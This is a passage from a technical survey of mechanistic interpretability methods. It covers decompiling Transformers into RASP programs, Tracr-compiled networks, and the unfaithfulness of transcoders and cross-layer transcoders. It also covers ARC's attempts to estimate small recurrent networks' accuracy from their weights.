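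Snapshots from training raise similar doubts. After 1,400 steps, the copying network was right on 99.9% of inputs of training length and 99.2% of those with 51 to 100 tokens, yet it could not be decompiled, whereas the finished network could. It seems more likely that much of the copying mechanism was already there and further training removed the dependence on layer normalization than that the mechanism appeared only at the very end. Huang and colleagues conclude only that layer normalization mattered until accuracy on the training lengths was perfect.

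A successful decompilation is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data covers too many different tasks. They think such a model may contain short programs for particular tasks, but have not tested this.

### Starting from a known program

*Tracr* (2023) avoids the problem of extracting a program from a Transformer by starting with the program. It introduces a compiler that turns RASP programs into Transformer weights, so researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose algorithm they already know. They would immediately spot an explanation that matches the outputs but gets the algorithm wrong, which is rarely possible with a trained network.

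Researchers can also use compiled components to test a specific claim about what a component of a trained network does. They replace that component with one compiled to do the claimed job and check whether the network still works.

However, compiled weights are unlike trained ones. *Tracr* lists realism and efficiency among its limitations and describes compiling a full language model as unlikely. A method could therefore succeed on compiled networks because their structure is unusually tidy. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) runs this risk. It uses the compiler to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trains a second network to translate the weights back into RASP code, so its training data includes no weights produced by ordinary training.

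Another way is to constrain the network so that it is a program from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) modified the Transformer so that it can still be trained with gradient-based methods and then automatically converted into readable code. Their networks use discrete values and keep the outputs of different heads separate instead of adding them together. They converted the trained networks into Python and used standard code-analysis tools to find the causes of errors. On a range of tasks, the networks performed about as well as ordinary Transformers of similar size.

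A Transformer Program reproduces its network exactly, including its mistakes, because the two are the same computation in different notation, so no threshold is needed. But the program explains only the constrained network. An ordinary Transformer trained on the same task might learn a different algorithm, just as changes to the attention layer shifted modular-addition networks between the clock and pizza algorithms. Transformer Programs suit someone who can choose the architecture, while decompilation is for networks that already exist.

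### Whether two networks run the same algorithm

Researchers can compare networks by comparing the programs extracted from them. The ten networks that found the most frequent letter had seven different patterns of surviving connections, but all ten gave the same program. The patterns differed in which heads performed the computation, and a D-RASP program doesn't depend on that.

A network's extracted program can also change during training while its behaviour stays nearly the same. At two points in training, Huang and colleagues decompiled the network that copies lists without repeated pairs. The network was at least 99.7% accurate at every length both times. The program from step 3,300 compared each token of the pair separately and added the two scores. The program from the end of training used an MLP to combine three tokens into one variable before comparing them. Huang and colleagues conclude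 that the mechanism kept changing after performance had levelled off. The evidence is tentative because the later program matches its network on only 91% of inputs, compared with 99% for the earlier one, so part of the difference could come from the extraction.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect whether two networks share an algorithm without extracting it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. They check whether a network's internal values are more similar to those of its own variants or the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can convert one set of values into the other.

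If both networks run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. If they run different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. With $f$ for the fraction of comparisons in which the variant is at least as close, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2f - 1|,$$

which is 1 when $f$ is one half and 0 when $f$ is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to find duplicates. From each program they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting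 groups, so the score reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches. All 600 networks gave nearly the same answers, so measuring how often their predictions agreed could not have separated the groups.

Sun and Toneva then measured congruity between language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva conclude that one could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B.

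The language-model result is weaker evidence than the test with RASP programs because models in one family share their training data and most of their design, which could make their internal values similar even if they used different algorithms. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with a GPT-2 model, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. A harder test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

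The method also needs some prior knowledge of each network. Sun and Toneva created variants of the language models by changing components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had identified. If a circuit was incomplete, some variants may have lost part of the real mechanism. A high score shows only that two networks are alike, so someone still has to work out what at least one of them does.

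## Transcoders that match a network's output by another route

Huang and colleagues obtained their programs by cutting down a network's own weights. A transcoder usually starts from random weights and is trained only to reproduce an MLP layer's output while using few features at a time, so it doesn't have to compute that output the way the layer does. In two toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew, transcoders reproduced the outputs by a different method.

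### From transcoders to replacement models

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a transcoder is a wide MLP with one hidden layer. From the original layer's input $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature's encoder vector, its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines its activation in $z$. Its decoder vector, its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, is its dictionary entry. Training minimizes

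$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where the second term is a sparsity penalty that keeps most activations at zero.

Transcoders make it easier to trace a computation through several layers. If feature $i$ in an early layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. The dot product is the same for every prompt. With sparse autoencoders, a researcher would have to trace the effect through all the neurons of the intervening MLP, and the result would change with the input.

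In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is therefore a sum over all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. A replacement model is the original network with these reconstructions in place of its MLP outputs.

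In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used replacement models to trace which features led to a particular answer in an 18-layer language model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

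To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants and held the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt whatever its features compute, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers therefore changed activations in both models and compared the effects. They call agreement under such changes mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers.

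### A memorized data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which a transcoder has a feature with no counterpart in the original. The original network takes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate of a training input is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs recovered the original network's neurons almost exactly.

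Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now added a feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, with $\lambda$ here a learned scale. It activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It would be a correct finding if the original had memorized $p$, but the original treats $p$ like any other input.

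The sparsity penalty favors memorization. A faithful transcoder needs three active features on $p$, one for each nonzero coordinate, and the single datapoint feature replaces all three. Using two fewer features on 5% of inputs lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1. The benefit is this reduction times the penalty's weight, which fits Olah's finding that memorization depends on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure.

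The saving requires the three ordinary features to be inactive on $p$. In Olah's transcoder, they had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$, which can cause errors elsewhere. For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the feature for the first coordinate be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, with the same pattern for the other two. The features for negative values are unchanged.

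| First three coordinates of the input | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

If inputs like those in the last two rows were common, training would discourage such large errors, but if they were rare, the errors would hardly affect the average loss.

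### Matching slopes as well as outputs

On $p$ itself, the outputs agree and only the slopes reveal the difference. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

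Each output depends only on its own input in the original network, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. The outputs are identical, yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices is only 0.58.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$ to the training loss. Computing it directly would be extremely expensive. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has almost 17 million entries, and it changes from one data point to the next. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and penalizes

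$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert^2,$$

which has the same expected value for a suitable constant $K$. Training software can compute these products without writing out either matrix, at the price of a noisier estimate. In the toy network, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also match slopes artificially, using features that have steep slopes but barely activate. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$ but a slope of 100, so it changes the Jacobian a lot and adds almost nothing to a penalty on the size of activations. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features.

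In a language model, matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Such models probably use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature is then spread over several neurons that also serve other features. If one active feature uses ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten values would also reproduce interference from those other features. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

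### Measurements on trained language models

The Jacobians of real transcoders are a poor match for those of the original MLPs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely copied a single MLP neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. They also trained other transcoders twice from different random weights. In most settings, more than half of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron copies.

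Part of the mismatch is unavoidable. Each active feature adds a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most, whatever the original's rank. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced features with small linear maps, each of which can add a matrix of higher rank, and got substantially better Jacobian agreement on the 18-layer model. In the same tests, ordinary transcoders seemed to match the original's Jacobian less well as they grew larger. Enlarging a transcoder may therefore bring its outputs closer to the original's while making its mechanism less faithful.

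Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstructing a layer well doesn't guarantee good predictions from the whole model. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for the result. This proxy reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions had a lower KL divergence from those of the original model. Some of what transcoders capture and these neurons miss therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

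A transcoder can be compared more directly with a language model whose parts are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. They gave a transcoder the same number of features and the same sparsity, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalized squared error was 0.01, but the output vectors of the true neurons had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with their closest matches in the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, at 0.038 and 0.465. The average similarity gives rarely active neurons the same weight as common ones, whereas the error mostly reflects the common ones, so part of the mismatch may lie in neurons that rarely affect the output.

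### Two steps replaced by a lookup table

Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ only to a limited extent from the original network's, because the transcoder replaces a single nonlinear step and has to match the original's values right after it. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder must also match the output of every layer, but it has more freedom because it can produce a later layer's output directly from features in an earlier one.

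*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what this freedom allows. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
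$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads the results of the first:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, the first layer gives $e = 1$, $f = 0$, $g = 0$ and $h = 1$. The second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, which means "true". If $d$ changes to −1, $c$ and $d$ are equal, so $h$ and $i$ both drop to 0.

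A cross-layer transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, had 32 features available in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features and none in the second layer. Four of the eight corresponded to the four input combinations for which the whole expression is true, and they set the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four each responded when one of the two XORs was false. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original network's second layer does.

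A single ReLU can implement one entry of such a lookup table. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ equals 1 on the input worked through above and 0 on the other 15 inputs.

Ablating $e$ to $h$ reveals the difference. Without their values, the second layer of the original computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ for every input, so the network can no longer recognize a true expression. Judging by the lookup table, the ablation should change nothing, because the table computes $i$ directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

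### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

A lookup table can use fewer active features than the original's method. Copies of the original's five neurons would have three active on each of the four true inputs, one on each of the eight inputs with exactly one true XOR, and none on the remaining four, for an average of 1.25. A complete table would have a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron, for an average of 0.75. The trained transcoder used more than either, about two active features per input, but like the table it needed none for the second layer.

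Cross-layer features make the shortcut cheaper still, because a feature that is already active can write to further layers at little or no extra cost. Some transcoders simply keep a fixed number of the most active features, and there the additional decoder vectors are free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does charge for them, but at a steep discount:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

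Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $c$ is a constant, and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to $N$ layers, $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is $\sqrt{N}$ times the length of one vector, not $N$ times. The tanh also levels off at 1. If $c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i$ is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is 0.96 before multiplying by $\lambda$. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer raises this to 0.99, but a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96.

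The researchers suggest summing the decoder vectors' separate lengths, so that writing to $N$ layers is penalized about $N$ times as much as writing to one. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers. One possible reason is that the tanh still levels off. In the example, doubling the value inside it from 2 to 4 raises the penalty only from 0.96 to just under 1. Another suggestion, which the researchers had not tested, is to let each feature write only to the next few layers.

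### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the researchers tested predictions of their explanation. If cross-layer transcoders replace later steps with shortcuts, their active features should be concentrated in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained under otherwise matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer.

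On several dozen prompts to Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across the layers. This comparison is less controlled, because the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects.

Neither result shows that the early features are shortcuts. Researchers designed cross-layer transcoders to merge repeated features, so some shift towards early layers is intended. If a network computes a feature once and then amplifies it over the next ten layers, a single early feature is a fair summary. Ameisen and colleagues report a case that may involve both a fair summary and a shortcut. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features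 in layer 1. But in the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder hides this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original network.

The most concrete disagreement concerns the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Ordinary transcoders attributed this prediction to two groups of features, one for words about selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license.

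The researchers found nothing in the cross-layer transcoder that matched the ordinary transcoders' verb features. The cross-layer transcoder mostly linked early features directly to the answer, as if the model had only memorized the text. The intervention is good evidence that the verb direction can influence the output, but it doesn't prove that the model normally computes that direction as an intermediate step. The researchers acknowledge that the model might rely on memorization here, in which case the extra structure would be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders.

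Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary result from two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly summarized the combined computation of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

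### Whether the steps matter if the outputs agree

A commenter on an online version of the paper asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder and the original network give very different outputs. The commenter suggested trying values other than +1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The SVD proxies for the bracket network would fail by this standard. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same risk for cross-layer transcoders, which could have no error on the training distribution and still compute a different function.

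Lange, one of the paper's authors, liked the proposed test but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both give the right answer for all numbers, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them, but an explanation of how one works would be false for the other. When another reader suggested that a one-layer transcoder could be faithful in the toy task, Lange answered that this was impossible because the original network works in two steps.

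The Boolean network itself can illustrate Lange's point. Consider a transcoder with eight features in the first layer. Four copy the original's neurons $e$ to $h$, and the other four write to $i$ and have the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3),$$

one for each combination of signs. For any inputs between −1 and 1, this transcoder gives exactly the original's values for $e$ to $i$. If $a$ and $b$ differ by at least 1, and so do $c$ and $d$, both compute $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3)$. Otherwise both give 0. An intermediate value such as 0.5 therefore can't expose the missing second step.

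The original and the eight-feature transcoder can differ on inputs outside this range. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while the eight-feature transcoder gives $i = 0$. The trained transcoder was fitted only to the 16 corner points, so it might well differ from the original even at intermediate values, as the reader expected.

Within the range, the eight-feature transcoder has no fault by the reader's standard, but by Lange's it is wrong about how the network reaches its answer. This matters in practice when someone intervenes in the network. Anyone who relied on this transcoder would expect the answer to stay the same if the second layer could no longer read $e$ to $h$, but it would change. If predictions about interventions count along with predictions about inputs, the reader also has a reason to reject the shortcut. The two positions would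 then disagree only about mechanisms that respond identically to every input and every intervention that anyone wants to make.

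## Recurrent networks with 10 to 432 parameters

Lange judged an explanation by whether it describes the network's actual steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, instead requires an explanation to yield a good estimate of how often the network is right. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that Jacob Hilton presented in January 2026, shows how hard this is. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The collection includes Transformers, but the three networks ARC analyses in detail are recurrent. They read a sequence one number at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest number.

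### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but it uses the word for estimates deduced from a network's structure rather than extrapolated from sample inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those hundred inputs and 0 for all the others, until there is a structural reason to expect something else.

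One way to judge such an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is $p$, testing $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

Sampling 1,000 random inputs estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points and takes roughly three million multiplications. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, either trained from different random seeds or made by adding noise to one network's weights. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about a network's structure, can always do at least as well as sampling.

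The other test is surprise accounting, which ARC described in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Each check in the explanation that would come out right by chance with probability $q$ adds $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of surprise. The total also includes any surprise left in the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network, which roughly measures how hard it would be to find such a network by chance. Neither test requires a guarantee, unlike the worst-case proofs for the maximum-finding network.

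### The 10-parameter network

Each network has a vector $h$ of hidden neurons, which starts at zero and changes with every number $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + u\,x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = V h_n$$

The smallest of the three has two neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, gives

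$$u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -a & b \\ c & -d \end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are positive and at most 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. The second logit minus the first is $\Delta = -P h^{(1)} + Q h^{(2)}$, where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the final values of the two neurons and $P$ and $Q$ are positive. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_0 < x_1$.

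If $x_0$ is positive, the final values are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(c x_0 - x_1)$, which leaves three cases:

- If $x_1 > c x_0$, only the first neuron is active. $\Delta$ is negative, which is correct because $x_1$ is larger.
- If $x_1 < a x_0$, only the second neuron is active. $\Delta$ is positive, which is correct because $x_0$ is larger.
- In between, both are active, and $\Delta = (aP + cQ)\,x_0 - (P+Q)\,x_1$.

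The third case includes the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes. The network switches its answer exactly there only if $aP + cQ$ equals $P + Q$. For example, $a = 0.8$ and $c = 1.2$ would work if $P = Q$. Negative values of $x_0$ give three more cases, with $b$ and $d$ in place of $a$ and $c$. In the trained network, the two coefficients match to within about one part in 2,048 for both signs of $x_0$.

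The predicted error rate follows from this mismatch. Near the line $x_0 = x_1$, a difference in slope of 1/2,048 corresponds to an angle of half that size in radians. The two wedges where the network is wrong therefore cover a total angle of 1/2,048. The test inputs come from a standard normal distribution, which makes all directions in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

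This estimate is very close to the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations to compute. By comparison, testing 10,000 random inputs would find fewer than one error on average.

| Step in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of 10 parameters and whether 4 of them are above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six cases | 0 |
| Compare the two coefficients in the four cases with one active neuron | 4 |
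| Check that the coefficients nearly match in the other two cases | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that selected the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Another count would probably need only 36 bits, because with one active neuron the ratio of the coefficients is $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, and the explanation has already compared these with 1. The threshold is also a rough judgement, so the conclusion depends more on the accurate error rate than on the exact number of bits.

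### From 32 to 432 parameters

The number of cases can grow exponentially with sequence length, so checking every case becomes impractical for long sequences. With 16 neurons and ten steps, there are $2^{160}$ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons. Most can't occur, but if even a tiny fraction did, checking them one by one would add far more surprise than the network's weights could account for.

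| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy that need different amounts of computation, and ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding than it is for the smallest network.

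For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for groups of neurons with a recognizable function. They found that neurons 2 and 4 track the running maximum and depend very little on the others. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4).$$

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

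Three more neurons use these values to compute a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, neuron 6 leaves out the second-latest number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. For the sequence 2, 5, 4, 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
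| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, leaving out the 4 does not change the maximum, so neurons 6 and 7 have the same value. Leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 4, so neuron 1's value is one lower. This comparison shows that 5 is the largest number and 4 is the second-largest.

The researchers then built a network by hand that computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions, and it reached 99% accuracy. But they could not extend this explanation to the rest of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and small errors in the approximate formulas matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

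### Why a better network is not an explanation

The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima are enough to solve the task, but the trained network may solve it differently. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't contain a neuron-for-neuron copy of it. The researchers also found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons.

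Measuring how often the two networks give the same answer would add little, because their accuracies guarantee that they agree on at least 94.3% of inputs. The hand-built network is right on at least 3.7% of inputs where the original is wrong. This extra accuracy is a mismatch, as it was when the cosine formula had a lower loss than its network.

The hand-built network is also a poor basis for estimating the original's accuracy. An estimate of 99% would be off by 3.7 percentage points, about the typical error from testing 33 random inputs. The hand-built version of the 10-parameter network is more informative, because it has the same pattern of signs as the trained one. It sets $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to exactly 1 and $P$ equal to $Q$, so the coefficients match. The researchers measured the original's small departures from this balance, which cause its errors.

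### Attempts by readers

Several readers worked on the 432-parameter network after ARC published it as a challenge. One described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This description explained 99.2% of the variance in the four neurons' values (about 95% on some subsets). The reader had not examined most of the other neurons or worked out how the network keeps track of positions.

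Keane proposed that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads further numbers, and that the output weights convert the angle into a position. In this account, a smaller offset, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. Once the pattern of active neurons is known, the remaining steps combine into one linear map, with a different map for each pair of positions.

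To see the mechanism more clearly, Keane replaced all but the two largest numbers with zeros, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. This suggests that its errors on ordinary sequences come from interference by the other eight numbers. An account of how the network handles two numbers alone would therefore predict almost no errors and can't explain the 95.3% accuracy on ordinary sequences. In reply, ARC's side asked for a mechanistic estimate, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane posted further analysis but wasn't sure it met this request.

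### Whether the standard is too demanding

It is possible to understand how an algorithm works without being able to calculate its success rate using less compute than running it would take. For example, the account of neurons 2 and 4 implies that neuron 2 would stay at zero if neuron 4 were ablated. That claim can be tested, and failing to beat sampling wouldn't make it wrong. Sampling is also unusually hard to beat here, because each run of such a small network takes so little compute.

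An explanation can beat sampling without being understandable to people. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

The objection is a convincing reason not to use the standard to decide whether a partial explanation has any value, but it is weaker when someone claims that an explanation is complete. An account of five neurons out of 16 leaves most of the network unexplained, which can be easy to miss when an idealized algorithm solves the task well. Requiring the explanation to predict the original network's error rate exposes the gap. Estimates of rare failures are also useful because testing N inputs gives almost no information about a failure that occurs less than once per N inputs.

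### Estimates for random networks

ARC's main progress in 2026 concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running it on any input. Their method follows the distribution of values through the network layer by layer. For instance, if the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

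The distributions inside the network are not exactly normal, so the method tracks higher-order cumulants as well as the means and covariances, which are the first two orders. The higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution and matter little in a wide random network. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks.

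At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

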